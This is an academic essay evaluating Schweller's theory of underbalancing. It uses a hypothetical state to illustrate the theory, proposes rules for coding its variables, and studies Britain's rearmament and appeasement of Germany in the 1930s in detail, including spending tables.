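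A state can also fail after its leaders have agreed to act. Suppose a united cabinet resolves to call up 200,000 men and parliament passes the law, but only 90,000 report for duty. Sok's version of the model cannot represent this failure, because in it social cohesion affects the outcome only through elite consensus. Schweller's distinction between willingness and ability implies that social cohesion should also affect the outcome directly, by changing how much the state can raise once it has decided to act, so the diagram needs a second arrow from social cohesion (A) to the outcome (Y).

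Elite consensus is the variable closest to the decision in this model, but it does not by itself explain that decision. Governments unsurprisingly tend to balance once their leaders have agreed to, and whether leaders can agree depends mostly on the other three variables, together with honest misjudgement. Elite consensus can still look like the most important variable because it is so close to the decision. Sok reads Schweller as saying that balancing depends primarily on the elite's calculation of costs and risks, and Syailendra left social cohesion and government vulnerability out of the Indonesian study on similar grounds.

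Sok's own results suggest the same. Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, at first courted China and criticised the United States, then returned to the American alliance in the second half of his term. Sok concludes that government vulnerability and social cohesion mattered most in this change. One case cannot establish a ranking for states in general, and the way Sok measured the variables makes the ranking doubtful even for this case, for reasons discussed below.

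### One invented state

Suppose a state called Corvia has an army of 200,000. Its neighbour has doubled its forces in three years and claims a Corvian province. The general staff advises that Corvia needs at least 350,000 trained men within two years. Corvia has 250,000 untrained men of military age, 175,000 in the north and 75,000 in the south, where most people reject the constitution and would ignore a call-up.

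A coalition governs with 104 of the 200 seats in parliament. One of its members, a farmers' party with eight seats, has feuded with the prime minister's party for years and will leave if the government introduces conscription. Every minister agrees that the neighbour is dangerous.

In the general model, the four conditions combine when the threat rises. Because the south is disaffected, the cabinet expects conscription there to produce riots instead of soldiers, so it considers conscripting only the north. It cannot do that either, because the government is vulnerable and without the farmers would have only 96 seats and lose its majority. The old feud prevents a bargain, because the farmers expect the prime minister's party to fill the new commands with its own supporters. Ministers therefore agree about the danger but not about the remedy, and they settle on recruiting 20,000 volunteers.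 Corvia underbalances, ending up with 220,000 men, 130,000 fewer than it needs.

The next case changes only the government's vulnerability. An election gives the coalition 128 seats, eight of them still held by the farmers. The threat, the south's hostility and the feud are unchanged, but the prime minister can now let the farmers leave and govern with 120. Parliament passes conscription for the north, 90% of those called report, and the army gains 157,500 men. This brings it to 357,500, just above the staff's minimum, so the response is adequate.

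The result is different if social cohesion changes instead. If the south accepts the state but the coalition still has 104 seats, conscription could bring in 225,000 men at the same rate of compliance. But the farmers would still block the law, so Corvia would still have 220,000. This assumes nothing else changes. Southern deputies who accept the constitution might vote for conscription, and the government would then no longer depend on the farmers. In that case, greater social cohesion would have reduced the government's vulnerability. In real states, cohesion and vulnerability probably change together quite often, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

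The example also assumes, without support from the theory, that a secure majority is enough to overcome a factional feud. If the farmers' party had controlled the war ministry or the loyalty of half the generals, the feud might have blocked conscription however many seats the prime minister had. Schweller's variables indicate which way each condition pushes, but not how to weigh conditions that push in opposite directions.

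### Too many combinations and no coding rules

The theory is cumbersome, with four variables and five schemes, and its definitions do not include rules for deciding from the evidence whether a variable is high or low in a given case. Four variables that can each be high or low give 16 possible combinations, and adding a middle value gives 81. Schweller tests the theory on interwar Britain and France, on France from 1877 to 1913 and on the war against Paraguay, which are far too few cases to separate the effects of so many combinations. A scholar who already knows that a state underbalanced is likely to find a scheme that fits, because there are five to choose from and no fixed way to read the evidence.

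The complexity alone does not make the theory untestable. Three of the variables have a clear expected effect on balancing, and so does elite consensus if it means consensus in favour of balancing. The theory therefore predicts that a state with more of these obstacles will usually respond less adequately than a similarly threatened state with fewer, and a modest number of cases could contradict that prediction. A researcher could also merge the variables into willingness and ability, leaving only four combinations, though this would hide the difference between a cabinet that sees no danger and one that sees it but cannot agree on what to do.

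The lack of coding rules is more damaging. During the Cold War, for example, the American elite broadly agreed on containing the Soviet Union but fought over tactics. George Kennan, the diplomat who gave containment its name, wanted to rely mainly on economic and political means. Paul Nitze, who succeeded him as head of the State Department's planning staff, oversaw a 1950 report calling for a huge military build-up. Later disputes over nuclear strategy and Vietnam were at least as heated. Schweller's definition of consensus includes agreement about remedies, so a strict reader could code the United States as divided for most of the Cold War, while a looser reader would count only the agreement on containment and code it as united. Because American military spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1953, the same case counts against the theory under the strict coding and supports it under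 the looser one.

### Coding rules for the four variables

The Cold War example is easier to handle if the test is whether the disagreement could have made the response inadequate. A researcher would start from the range of adequate responses, list the people whose consent the policy needed, and find out what each would support. If there was at least one programme within that range that all of them would have accepted, there was a balancing consensus, even if they argued fiercely about which programme was best. If someone able to block the policy would accept only programmes below the range, there was no such consensus. Under this test, a dispute between supporters of bombers and supporters of tanks matters only if it leaves the country without enough of either.

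Researchers should also measure each variable with evidence that does not already include another variable or the outcome. Syailendra's questions about elite views, which Sok reuses, show how easily one variable can enter the measure of another. They cover whether leaders agree that a threat exists, and whether they agree on its nature and extent, the best remedy, and the domestic political risks and costs of acting. The last question brings government vulnerability into the measure of elite opinion. Sok uses the questions to assess elite cohesion, although they mostly measure consensus. To measure cohesion separately, a researcher could look at how leaders grouped themselves on matters unrelated to the threat, preferably in the years before it arose.

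Sok's treatment of social cohesion has a similar problem. The thesis relies largely on surveys of what Filipinos thought about China and the United States. In a 2018 survey by the polling institute Social Weather Stations, 84% opposed the government's inaction over Chinese conduct in disputed waters, and a year later 78% thought relations with the United States more important than relations with China. These answers show agreement about foreign policy, but people who agree that China is dangerous may still refuse to pay taxes to a government run by people of another region or religion. Better evidence would be survey answers about trust in other groups and in the courts, or regional differences in compliance with the law.

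The surveys also show why government vulnerability needs its own measure. Duterte kept high approval ratings while most of the public opposed this part of his policy, so a researcher who treated the 84% as evidence of vulnerability would have overestimated the danger to the government. Seats in parliament, the time left before an election, defections and coup attempts are safer indicators, as long as the researcher records them as they stood before the defence decision. Otherwise a government that fell because it proposed conscription will appear to have been weak before the proposal.

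Finally, a researcher should specify how the ratings combine before looking at the outcome. For instance, the rule might be that a hostile veto player is enough to predict underbalancing, while low social cohesion predicts it only if the available recruits and revenue cannot supply the required force. Two people who do not know how the state responded should then rate the same documents separately and report how often they agree. Hiding the outcome from them is nearly impossible for Britain in 1938 but quite feasible for less famous crises. The sample must also include threatened states that armed in time, since their cabinets may have been just as divided.

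## Britain in the 1930s: disagreement among leaders

Britain in the 1930s had few of the domestic weaknesses that Schweller links to underbalancing. Its constitution was secure and its government had an enormous majority. Schweller explains its slow response by a trade-off between stability at home and security abroad. In Stangler's account of his argument, British elites refused to risk their ability to stabilise domestic politics, and rejected a balance-of-power strategy because it would have put domestic policy at the mercy of allies. By the time they agreed that Germany was a threat, they had split, in Herrington's summary, between supporters of a more active appeasement and supporters of Churchill's call for an alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

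The table codes Britain on the four variables, judging elite consensus by what those able to block a programme would accept.

| Variable | 1933–35 | 1936–38 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus on an adequate response | Low, except on air defence from mid-1934 | Low on the army and on allies | High on arms by April; incomplete on allies |
| Elite cohesion | Fairly high | Fairly high | Fairly high |
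| Government vulnerability | Low in parliament, but ministers feared the next election | Low | Low |
| Social cohesion | Fairly high | Fairly high | High |

### Three possible enemies

In November 1933 the cabinet still put the Far East first among its defence priorities, because Japan had seized Manchuria two years earlier. It then asked the Defence Requirements Sub-Committee, a group of service chiefs and senior officials, how to repair the worst gaps in Britain's forces. The committee's report of February 1934 called Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" but treated Japan as the more immediate danger. Its members were divided over this ranking. Robert Vansittart, the head of the Foreign Office, and Warren Fisher, the head of the Treasury, thought Germany mattered most, and Fisher wanted to mend relations with Japan so that Britain could concentrate on Germany. Ernle Chatfield, the head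 of the navy, was preparing for war with Japan.

Ministers leaned towards Fisher's view. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, told the Commons in July 1934 that Britain's frontier now lay on the Rhine. In October Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, and the foreign secretary, John Simon, suggested a non-aggression pact with Japan. The navy kept its priorities. In June 1935 it welcomed a treaty that let Germany build a fleet up to 35% of the size of Britain's, because a limit on German ships would leave more British ones free for the Far East.

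Italy became a potential enemy of Britain after it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. British planners had assumed that they need not prepare for war with Italy, and the cabinet dropped this assumption only in July 1937. Anthony Eden, who became foreign secretary in December 1935, thought Mussolini's promises worthless. Chamberlain, prime minister from May 1937, believed that an agreement could draw Italy away from Germany, and Eden resigned over this disagreement in February 1938.

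In November 1937, the chiefs of staff advised that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be strong enough to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. They asked the government to use diplomacy to reduce the number of its enemies. Conciliating one of the three could therefore be a sensible way to prepare against the others, and people who disagreed about which country to conciliate could all claim to be following military advice.

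The opposition was divided in another way. Most Labour MPs detested the German and Italian regimes, but they wanted the League of Nations to restrain aggressors collectively and did not trust the government with more arms. They voted against the annual service estimates until July 1937, when the parliamentary party voted 45 to 39 to abstain. Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, warned about Germany from 1933 but was slow to condemn Japan or Italy.

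By the summer of 1934, most ministers and officials agreed that Germany was the greatest long-term danger. They took almost five more years to agree on whether a settlement could satisfy Germany and whether Britain should send an army to the Continent. The 1934 committee had asked for a force that could help hold the Low Countries. Ministers cut the request, and in December 1937 they ranked a continental campaign last among the army's tasks. They reversed that decision in February 1939, after reports that Germany might attack the Netherlands. Germany's occupation of Prague in March ended most of the remaining hopes of a settlement. Britain guaranteed Poland on 31 March and announced conscription on 26 April. Labour voted against conscription, and ministers still disagreed about an alliance with Moscow.

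Chamberlain's consent was essential throughout, both while he was chancellor and after he became prime minister. He supported a larger air force from 1934, but for most of the period he opposed equipping the army to fight in Europe. If the 1934 advice was the minimum adequate response, Britain had a balancing consensus on air power more than four years before it had one on the army.

### A united leadership and a loyal society

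Herrington's summary describes the division between Churchill's supporters and Chamberlain's as low elite cohesion. It looks more like low consensus, because the two groups were not lasting factions. Most of the Conservatives who had rebelled with Churchill over self-government for India in the early 1930s did not follow him over Germany, and many of Eden's friends had supported the government on India. Churchill was also outside the government, so his dissent did not divide its leadership.

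The National Government, a coalition of Conservatives with smaller groups of Liberals and former Labour ministers, lost several free-trading ministers over tariffs in 1932. Its leadership then passed without a struggle from Ramsay MacDonald to Baldwin in 1935 and to Chamberlain in 1937. No other cabinet minister resigned with Eden or with Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, who left in October 1938 in protest at the Munich agreement. According to The New York Review of Books, Chamberlain had ousted Vansittart, an opponent of appeasement, shortly before he replaced Eden with Lord Halifax.

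These departures left Chamberlain with colleagues who mostly shared his views. Schweller expects a cohesive leadership to help a state balance, but in 1938 cohesion helped Chamberlain pursue a settlement with Germany that his senior diplomat had opposed. Cohesion seems to make it easier for leaders to carry out whatever policy they favour, including a mistaken one.

British society was unequal but not disloyal. A general strike had stopped much of the country for nine days in 1926, and nearly three million people were out of work in early 1933. Yet the British Union of Fascists never won a seat in parliament, and the Communists won only one in 1935. When the government began conscription in 1939, about one in fifty of the first men to register claimed conscientious objection. Low social cohesion would have produced far more resistance. Schweller's argument could still hold if ministers believed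 society was more fragile than it proved to be, but then the cause would be the leaders' belief rather than an actual division in society.

### The majority and the next election

The National Government won 554 of the 615 seats in the Commons in 1931 and about 430 in November 1935. No vote in parliament could realistically have removed it, and it did not have to call another election until late 1940. Even in October 1938, when about thirty Conservatives abstained rather than endorse the Munich agreement, the government won the vote by 366 to 144. Government vulnerability, as Schweller defines it, was therefore low for most of the decade.

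Ministers worried about elections before 1935. In October 1933 Labour won a by-election in East Fulham, in London, turning a Conservative majority of more than 14,000 into a Labour one of nearly 5,000. Housing and unemployment were also issues there, but Baldwin read the result as a vote for peace. He told the Commons in November 1936 that nothing would have made defeat "more certain" than calling an election in those years and demanding rearmament. During the 1935 campaign he asked for a mandate to repair the country's defences and promised "no great armaments".

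This fear had some basis, although the size of the majority made it look exaggerated. In 1935 the government's parties won only a little over half of the votes, so a moderate swing could have lost them many seats. *The Main Political Issues 1914–1995* (2024), a history text for schools, attributes part of the Conservatives' success to their claim to be the party of moderation and consensus, which Baldwin used skilfully. A party with that appeal risked losing more by seeming warlike than its number of seats suggests.

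Fear of voters can help explain Britain's caution from 1933 to 1935, when Germany was still weak enough to stop fairly easily, but it explains little of the most consequential decision that followed. If voters had been the main obstacle, ministers should have approved the army they had postponed once the 1935 election was over. They did expand rearmament in 1936, which partly supports the electoral argument. But in December 1937, with almost three years left before they had to call an election, they ranked the continental army last among their defence priorities.

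Stangler also describes a different electoral motive in Schweller's account, in which Chamberlain stood to gain politically from a peaceful settlement and opposed Churchill partly for electoral reasons. This is plausible, but most leaders hope their policies will be popular. To show that the motive mattered, a historian would need evidence that Chamberlain rejected a stronger programme he otherwise thought necessary.

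### What the public would accept

Baldwin's claim about voters is hard to check because Britain had no regular polls before 1937. The closest substitute is the Peace Ballot, which the League of Nations Union, a large pressure group, organised in 1934 and 1935. Volunteers took the questions from door to door, and about 11.6 million people answered, more than a third of the adult population. Around nine in ten supported reducing armaments by international agreement. If one nation attacked another, 87% thought the other nations should combine to stop it by economic measures, and 59% thought they should use military measures if necessary. On military measures, 20% said no and the rest gave no clear answer.

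Nearly three-quarters of the people who answered yes or no on military measures said yes, so the answers are not evidence of a pacifist country. They are not evidence of support for rearmament either, because the ballot did not ask about it and many respondents may have hoped that the League would make it unnecessary. The respondents were also people willing to answer, not a representative sample. Ministers could have used the ballot to justify either joining a coalition or avoiding a national arms programme.

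The early Gallup polls are more direct evidence of public opinion. In March 1938, after Germany had annexed Austria, 33% of respondents wanted Britain to promise to help Czechoslovakia if Germany did the same there, 43% did not, and the rest had no opinion. In October 1938, 72% favoured higher spending on arms, and roughly nine in ten of those with an opinion did not believe Hitler's statement that he had no more territorial ambitions in Europe. So by the autumn of 1938, the public would apparently have accepted faster internal balancing, though earlier that year it had been much less willing to take on a new commitment to an ally.

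Chamberlain was more reluctant. On 31 October 1938 he told the cabinet that the press and the country had overemphasized rearmament since the Munich agreement. He was willing to speed up existing programmes, but he warned that enlarging them could start a new arms race. If the polls are roughly right, public opinion was not holding him back.

### Where the disagreement came from

The lack of elite consensus therefore explains most of Britain's underbalancing. Electoral fear explains some of it before 1936, elite cohesion does not fit Schweller's prediction, and social cohesion matters mainly through ministers' fears. This does not explain why capable people who read the same reports disagreed for so long.

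British policy in the 1930s had partly external causes. Britain had possessions on several continents and faced three possible enemies, which even a united elite could still have had trouble ranking. The navy had good reason to fear Japan, which had a powerful fleet and, from December 1941, used it to overrun British territories from Hong Kong to Singapore. In *Opening the Black Box*, Oswell (2013) compares structural and neoclassical realist accounts of British policy and finds that the distribution of power explains its general direction, and that domestic factors, from leadership to public opinion, explain significant departures from the structural theory's predictions.

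Domestic politics matters more when the question narrows to how Britain should respond to Germany. The 1934 committee had ranked the dangers and proposed forces to meet them, and ministers chose which recommendations to accept. Britain's long list of enemies explains why ministers wanted fewer enemies, but not why they gave up the force best suited to the one they considered most dangerous.

### Were they buying time?

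Ripsman and Levy distinguish three uses of appeasement: to resolve grievances, to placate a lesser threat in order to concentrate on a greater one, and to buy time. They place British policy towards Germany mainly in the third category. Chamberlain's approach to Italy, which followed the chiefs of staff's advice, looks like the second. If both descriptions are right, much of what looks like hesitation was preparation, and British policy is far less puzzling.

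Barros, Imlay and Resnick replied to the article in 2009. The documents would have to show that ministers expected war with Germany, compared how fast the two sides were arming, and tried to use the time they gained to support the argument against its critics. Critics would need evidence that ministers hoped for a lasting settlement or slowed rearmament for reasons unrelated to a timetable. Evidence that Germany gained more from the delay would not refute the argument, because it concerns what ministers intended.

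The evidence on what British leaders expected of Hitler is mixed. The historian Richard Evans, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, concludes that the British misunderstood Hitler's intentions, though he asks whether they had much choice. Lexden, the Conservative Party's official historian, disputes Evans's portrait of a trusting Chamberlain, noting that Chamberlain described Hitler to the American ambassador as "completely ruthless in any of his aims and methods". But Chamberlain also wrote to one of his sisters in September 1938 that Hitler, despite the ruthlessness in his face, seemed a man who could be relied on to keep his word. Chamberlain could think Hitler cruel and still expect him to keep an agreement, so evidence of personal distrust does not settle what Chamberlain expected.

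Christopher Layne's version of the argument fits these statements better. According to *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda 2022), Layne argues that Chamberlain wanted time to make Britain strong enough to avoid a war. Chamberlain expected British bombers to threaten Germany with unacceptable damage and air defences to stop it from winning quickly. The British empire would have the advantage in a long war, so Hitler would negotiate. A History News Network article similarly describes Chamberlain and his adviser Horace Wilson as motivated by the desire to prevent war. On this reading, they were trying to deter Germany but had not concluded that it was unappeasable.

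Pischedda accepts that British leaders meant to buy time, partly because Chamberlain spoke of it consistently in public and in letters to his sisters. But the balance shifted toward Germany. On an index that combines military, industrial and demographic strength, Germany's share of great-power capabilities rose from 14% in 1934 to 24% in 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5% to 13%. French divisions outnumbered German ones on the western front by five to one in 1938 but by only two and a half to one a year later. Germany's panzer divisions meanwhile increased from three to six.

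Pischedda's explanation is competition neglect, the tendency to focus on one's own strength and think too little about a competitor's. In experiments, people deciding whether to enter a contest of skill forget that the other entrants are also likely to be skilled. To decide whether to wait, British leaders needed to know whether Britain would later be stronger relative to Germany. They tended to consider an easier question, whether Britain would be better armed than it was now, and the answer was nearly always yes. Pischedda tests this explanation on British policy in 1937 and 1938 and finds more support for it than for the alternative that leaders compared the two sides but got the comparison wrong.

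Competition neglect matters for Schweller's theory because even a united cabinet, without party quarrels or frightened ministers, could make the same mistake. However, it explains the decision to wait better than it explains how Britain used the time. A government that thought only about its own readiness should still have wanted to become ready quickly, but Chamberlain resisted enlarging the programmes after Munich. The argument also depends on how weak Britain was initially. Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* challenges the common belief that Britain had disarmed in the 1920s and early 1930s. If Britain was stronger than that belief suggests, it had less need to delay.

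Buying time and domestic obstruction are compatible explanations. Ministers may have made concessions to gain time, then wasted some of it because they could not agree on what to build.

### Balancing in the air and at sea

The political scientist Steven Lobell challenges the charge that Britain underbalanced. He argues that leaders respond to the components of another state's power that threaten them most, rather than to its total power. For Britain in the 1930s, these were the German air force, which might bomb it into surrender; the Japanese navy, which threatened trade and the Dominions; and the Italian navy, which could cut the Mediterranean route to India. Britain armed against all three and, because money was short, treated its enemies' armies as a secondary concern. A scholar who looked only at total strength, or at the British army, would miss this response.

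The production figures support Lobell's account. British factories built roughly 2,800 aircraft in 1938 against Germany's 5,200, and nearly 8,000 in 1939 against about 8,300. The Royal Navy remained far stronger than the German fleet. In the last year of peace, Britain also extended its radar chain and replaced many of its obsolete fighters. Its leaders had identified the danger early, and the country made a substantial effort to meet it, so it is wrong to say that Britain simply failed to balance.

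But the German air force continued to grow faster than the British one. Pischedda calculates that between October 1938 and September 1939 the number of German military aircraft rose by 179% and the number of British ones by 91%. A country whose aircraft production is catching up with its rival's may still be adding fewer aircraft.

Lobell's evidence would rebut the charge of underbalancing only if it also showed that the components leaders ranked lower were in fact less dangerous to Britain. The argument is weakest here because the air threat depended on the German army. German fighters lacked the range to escort bombers from Germany to Britain, and Pischedda argues that Germany could not have sustained a bombing campaign without first conquering France or Belgium. A British army that helped defend those countries would therefore also have helped protect Britain from air attack.

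British leaders could see the need for a continental force at the time. The 1934 committee had justified one partly as a way to keep German bombers out of the Low Countries, and Baldwin's remark about the Rhine expressed the same concern. Judged by the advice ministers had, Britain balanced at sea and, with some delay, in the air, but underbalanced on land until early 1939. The argument that France would do most of the fighting justifies this only if there is evidence that ministers had good reason to think the French army could hold without British troops. Belgium's return to neutrality in 1936 made that army's task harder.

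## Fiscal limits and the choice between arms and welfare

British ministers who opposed an army for the Continent usually said that the country could not afford one. Such a claim can mean that a state lacks the resources, that it has them but cannot extract them, or that its leaders will not accept the political consequences of extracting them. A lack of resources excuses a weak response. In the other two cases, the obstacle is domestic, and the weak response may well be underbalancing.

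### Poverty, weak extraction and reluctance

Estonia lacked the resources in 1939, when it had fewer people than the Soviet army had soldiers. In *State building for future wars*, the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro (2006) considers states that have resources but struggle to extract them. He starts from a state's external vulnerability, which depends on the distribution of power, geography and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A vulnerable state has reason to copy the leading powers' military practices or devise new ones. Whether it can do so depends on its state power, Taliaferro's term for the ability to extract resources from society through taxation, requisition and expropriation. State power depends on the state's institutions and on nationalism and ideology, which affect how willingly people pay and serve. A vulnerable state with little state power is likely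 to keep its old methods, even if its leaders know they are inadequate.

*Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro 2009) illustrates this with China and Japan, which both faced Western pressure in the mid-nineteenth century. China was far larger, but the ruling Qing dynasty was also fighting rebellions and could not mobilise enough resources to defend the empire. Later reforms prolonged the dynasty but did not halt China's relative decline. In Japan, a group of samurai overthrew the shogunate in 1867–68, and the new leaders spent twenty years copying European armies and institutions. They introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873.

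A state's ability to raise revenue does not by itself produce arms. Borges, Smith and Eslami (2025), in *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing*, note that Russia's tax revenue rose from 9.2% of GDP in 1998 to 24.5% in 2006, but that thorough military reform began only after the war with Georgia in 2008. They argue that leaders convert capacity into arms only after a shock convinces them that their forces are inadequate. Their description of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as balancing against the West is contentious, but the delay between revenue growth and military reform doesn't depend on it.

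Britain in the 1930s could draw heavily on its people and economy. It had conscripted millions of men in the First World War, and in the Second it would devote more than half of its national income to fighting. Its officials also knew how to mobilise an economy. In *Between the Wars*, a chapter of their official history of the war economy, Hancock and Gowing (1949) describe a 1929 Treasury memorandum on prices in a great war that proposed heavy taxation, rationing, import controls and limits on prices, wages and profits. The Treasury intended these measures for wartime, and the government was unwilling to impose them in peace.

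The records should show whether weak extraction or reluctant leaders held a state back. Extraction is weak if the government imposes a tax and the money does not come in, while reluctant leaders never propose the tax because they fear the consequences for themselves or their party.

### A leader under pressure from both sides

Trubowitz and Harris's *When states appease* (2014) explains appeasement by two conditions. One is geopolitical slack, the freedom of action a state has when it faces no serious threat. The other is whether the leader's party and its supporters would rather spend on arms or on domestic purposes ("guns or butter").

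If slack is low and the coalition prefers arms, the leader can balance without losing supporters. If slack is high, a coalition that prefers arms may favour expansion, while one that prefers domestic spending can safely keep the military small. The leader faces a dilemma when slack is low but the coalition prefers domestic spending. Voters may punish the leader for neglecting the threat, but the leader's own supporters will object to paying for arms. The leader then looks for a cheaper way to reduce the danger, which may be appeasement or buck-passing.

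Trubowitz and Harris place Chamberlain in this position. He had made his name as a domestic reformer, and his party needed working-class votes after a 1918 law tripled the electorate. The Conservatives had also learned that a small loss of votes could mean defeat, having won 344 seats with 38.5% of the vote in 1922 but only 258 with 38% in 1923.

In neoclassical realism, international pressure comes first and domestic politics modifies the response. Trubowitz and Harris treat the two as independent causes and do not assume that either matters more. The two approaches make different predictions about secure, cohesive governments. Schweller expects them to balance more readily, whereas Trubowitz and Harris expect them to appease if their supporters want the money spent at home. Chamberlain's government was secure and cohesive and still appeased Germany, so Britain fits the Trubowitz and Harris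 model better on this point. Britain is also a fairly independent test of the model, because Trubowitz had already developed it in a book about American presidents.

A coalition's preference between arms and welfare is hard to measure. The Conservative coalition included people who wanted better housing, businessmen who wanted low taxes and imperialists who wanted a strong navy. If a scholar infers the coalition's preference from the policy the government adopted, any policy will fit the model. The public's preferences were also changing, and by October 1938 polls showed that the public wanted more rearmament than Chamberlain did.

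Arms and welfare do not always compete. When workers and factories are idle, a government can borrow to buy weapons and create jobs in the process. The choice becomes hard when the economy nears full capacity, or when leaders have ruled out more borrowing and taxation.

### What Britain and Germany spent

British defence spending more than tripled in five years, but Germany's grew much faster. The German figures below are rounded estimates, because the regime hid part of its spending by paying arms firms with bills drawn on a shell company. They are converted to pounds at the official exchange rate, which overvalued the mark, so the shares of national output are a better basis for comparison.

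| Financial year | Britain (£ million) | Share of output | Germany (£ million) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933–34 | 108 | 2–3% | 140 | 3% |
| 1934–35 | 114 | 2–3% | 320 | 6% |
| 1935–36 | 137 | 3% | 490 | 8% |
| 1936–37 | 186 | 4% | 880 | 13% |
| 1937–38 | 262 | 5% | 950 | 13% |
| 1938–39 | 383 | 7% | 1,400 | 17% |

The Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, estimates that Britain's defence budget rose from 2.2% of GDP in 1933 to 6.9% in 1938. In 1936–37, Germany spent about three times as large a share of its output on defence as Britain did.

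These totals include pay, food and upkeep. *Early Replacement, 1934–1938* (Postan, 1952), part of the official history of British war production, gives separate estimates for equipment and stores, which show more clearly how the government divided rearmament money. The totals from 1937 include small sums for the government's own arms factories.

| Year ending March | Army (£ million) | Navy (£ million) | Air force (£ million) | Total (£ million) |
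|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 6.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 37.2 |
| 1935 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 | 42.6 |
| 1936 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 60.7 |
| 1937 | 21.4 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 104.2 |
| 1938 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 182.2 |
| 1939 | 67.6 | 82.9 | 109.9 | 273.1 |

Spending on the air force overtook spending on the navy in 1937–38. Spending on army equipment grew almost tenfold, and its share of the total rose from 19% to 25%, so the army was not short of money for the whole period. But it started from very little, and much of its money went on anti-aircraft guns for home defence, which were no use for defending Belgium.

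### How the Treasury rationed rearmament

Britain had no defence ministry. Each service had its own minister, who bargained with the Treasury every year, and until 1936 only the prime minister was responsible for defence as a whole. This gave the chancellor great influence over strategy. Norman Gibbs's official history *Grand Strategy* (1976) concludes that Chamberlain's own views shaped defence policy earlier than one would expect even of a chancellor.

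The cuts of 1934 show this influence. The Defence Requirements Sub-Committee had asked for about £40 million for the army over five years. At Chamberlain's urging, ministers halved this and gave the air force more than the committee had recommended. The cut to the army saved about £4 million a year, roughly a thousandth of national income. Chamberlain's budget that April had reduced income tax by sixpence in the pound, which cost the Treasury more than £20 million a year. Britain could have paid for the army the committee proposed in 1934, whatever limits it faced later.

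In early 1936 the cabinet approved a much larger rearmament programme, but it agreed that March that the work must proceed "without restriction on social services", and it told the armed forces not to interfere with normal trade. According to Postan, Scheme F, the first substantial expansion of the air force, was to supply more than 8,000 aircraft in three years. The government put back its completion date by six months, openly saying that it did so to protect industry from dislocation. After two years the air force had received only 4,500 of the aircraft, some 3,000 of them ordered under earlier programmes.

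Ministers also feared that higher taxes would bring back the depression. The standard rate of income tax rose modestly, from 22.5% in 1934 to 27.5% in 1938; by 1941 it was 50%. In April 1937 Chamberlain proposed a bolder measure, a tax on the growth of business profits called the National Defence Contribution. Share prices fell, financiers and Conservative MPs protested, and by June the government had replaced it with a flat 5% tax on profits. As Trubowitz and Harris would expect, the resistance came from the government's own supporters, but those supporters were defending their profits rather than welfare.

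Borrowing was less painful. In February 1937 the government asked parliament for authority to borrow up to £400 million for defence over five years, according to Hansard (1937), the record of parliamentary debates. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, called this unprecedented in peacetime. In Hansard's *Defence Loans*, Chamberlain did not dispute this, and dismissed the sums borrowed for military works between 1895 and 1905 as trifling by comparison. The public seems to have met a five-year defence bill of £1,500 million with "philosophic calm", according to the Dominion's *Became Inevitable*, a report from London in a New Zealand newspaper. Hansard's record of the February 1939 debate shows that John Simon, by then chancellor, asked parliament to double the borrowing limit to £800 million.

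### Finance as a weapon

The Treasury also had a strategic argument for restraint. Its officials thought Germany might win a short war but would lose a long one, because Britain could import food and materials from around the world while its navy blockaded Germany. Britain would need gold, foreign currency and credit to pay for those imports. If it used up these reserves and its credit on arms before the war, it might be unable to keep fighting. Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, therefore called economic stability a "fourth arm", alongside the navy, army and air force.

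The argument had some merit, since Britain had almost run out of gold and dollars by early 1941, when American Lend-Lease aid relieved the shortage. But a country has to survive the opening campaign before it can fight a long war. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* calls this the central dilemma of British rearmament, since rearming too slowly exposed the country to defeat before its long-term strengths could take effect. The Treasury's strategy thus depended on France holding out, but its limits on spending reduced the help Britain could give the French.

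Inskip, the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence, applied the argument to the services in his review of December 1937. The chiefs of staff normally reported as a committee, but according to Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, each gave evidence for his own service for this review, in effect bidding against the others. Inskip put air defence and the protection of trade routes first, then the defence of the empire, and finally help for allies. Chatfield, who chaired the chiefs of staff, agreed that Britain could not afford both the navy and air force it needed and the army the War Office wanted. In a further report in February 1938, Inskip divided the money among the departments.

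The War Office did not entirely comply. It cut its anti-aircraft programme more than it cut its expeditionary force, and kept enough ammunition for three regular divisions to fight defensively in Europe. A Treasury official complained that it was "clinging to an army capable of fighting in the Continental role". Peden concludes that army policy changed less than Inskip's report implied. Even so, these divisions would have contributed little to a land war against Germany.

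### Could Britain have afforded more?

The strongest evidence for real limits concerns foreign payments and factory capacity, not the government's budget. A government that can borrow at home can pay its own workers, but it cannot print the dollars needed for imported machine tools and metals. Peden points out that the economist John Maynard Keynes himself regarded the balance of payments as the central problem, although many later critics thought Britain could have financed rearmament by following his theory. Rearmament increased imports and took engineers and factories away from exports. From the spring of 1938, investors also moved money out of London to safer places. Germany also had growing difficulty paying for imports, even though it controlled trade, capital and labour much more tightly than Britain.

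Skilled labour was scarce even though many people were unemployed, because an unemployed miner could not quickly become a toolmaker. Postan writes that by the beginning of 1938 aircraft orders had reached the limit of what the industry could produce. More money that year would have bought few additional aircraft before 1939. Peden argues that, in the time available, Britain could have produced more for the army only by producing less for the air force.

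The historian Christopher Price rejects the Treasury's case. *A Different Kind of Nation* (Price 1998) takes its title from Simon's argument in March 1938 that Britain could not spend what the air force proposed without becoming a different kind of nation. Simon mentioned that Germany had got rid of its war debt and had poorer social services. Price argues that Britain's weakness was a recent political choice. Since 1932, tariffs favouring trade within the empire had given Britain protected markets and a secure base for rearmament. But Chamberlain's government moved back towards freer trade, sought American goodwill and refused to control the movement of money abroad. In *Britain, America and Rearmament*, Price (2001) calls the country's war potential "massive" and argues that its leaders rejected rearmament in the hope of eventual American support.

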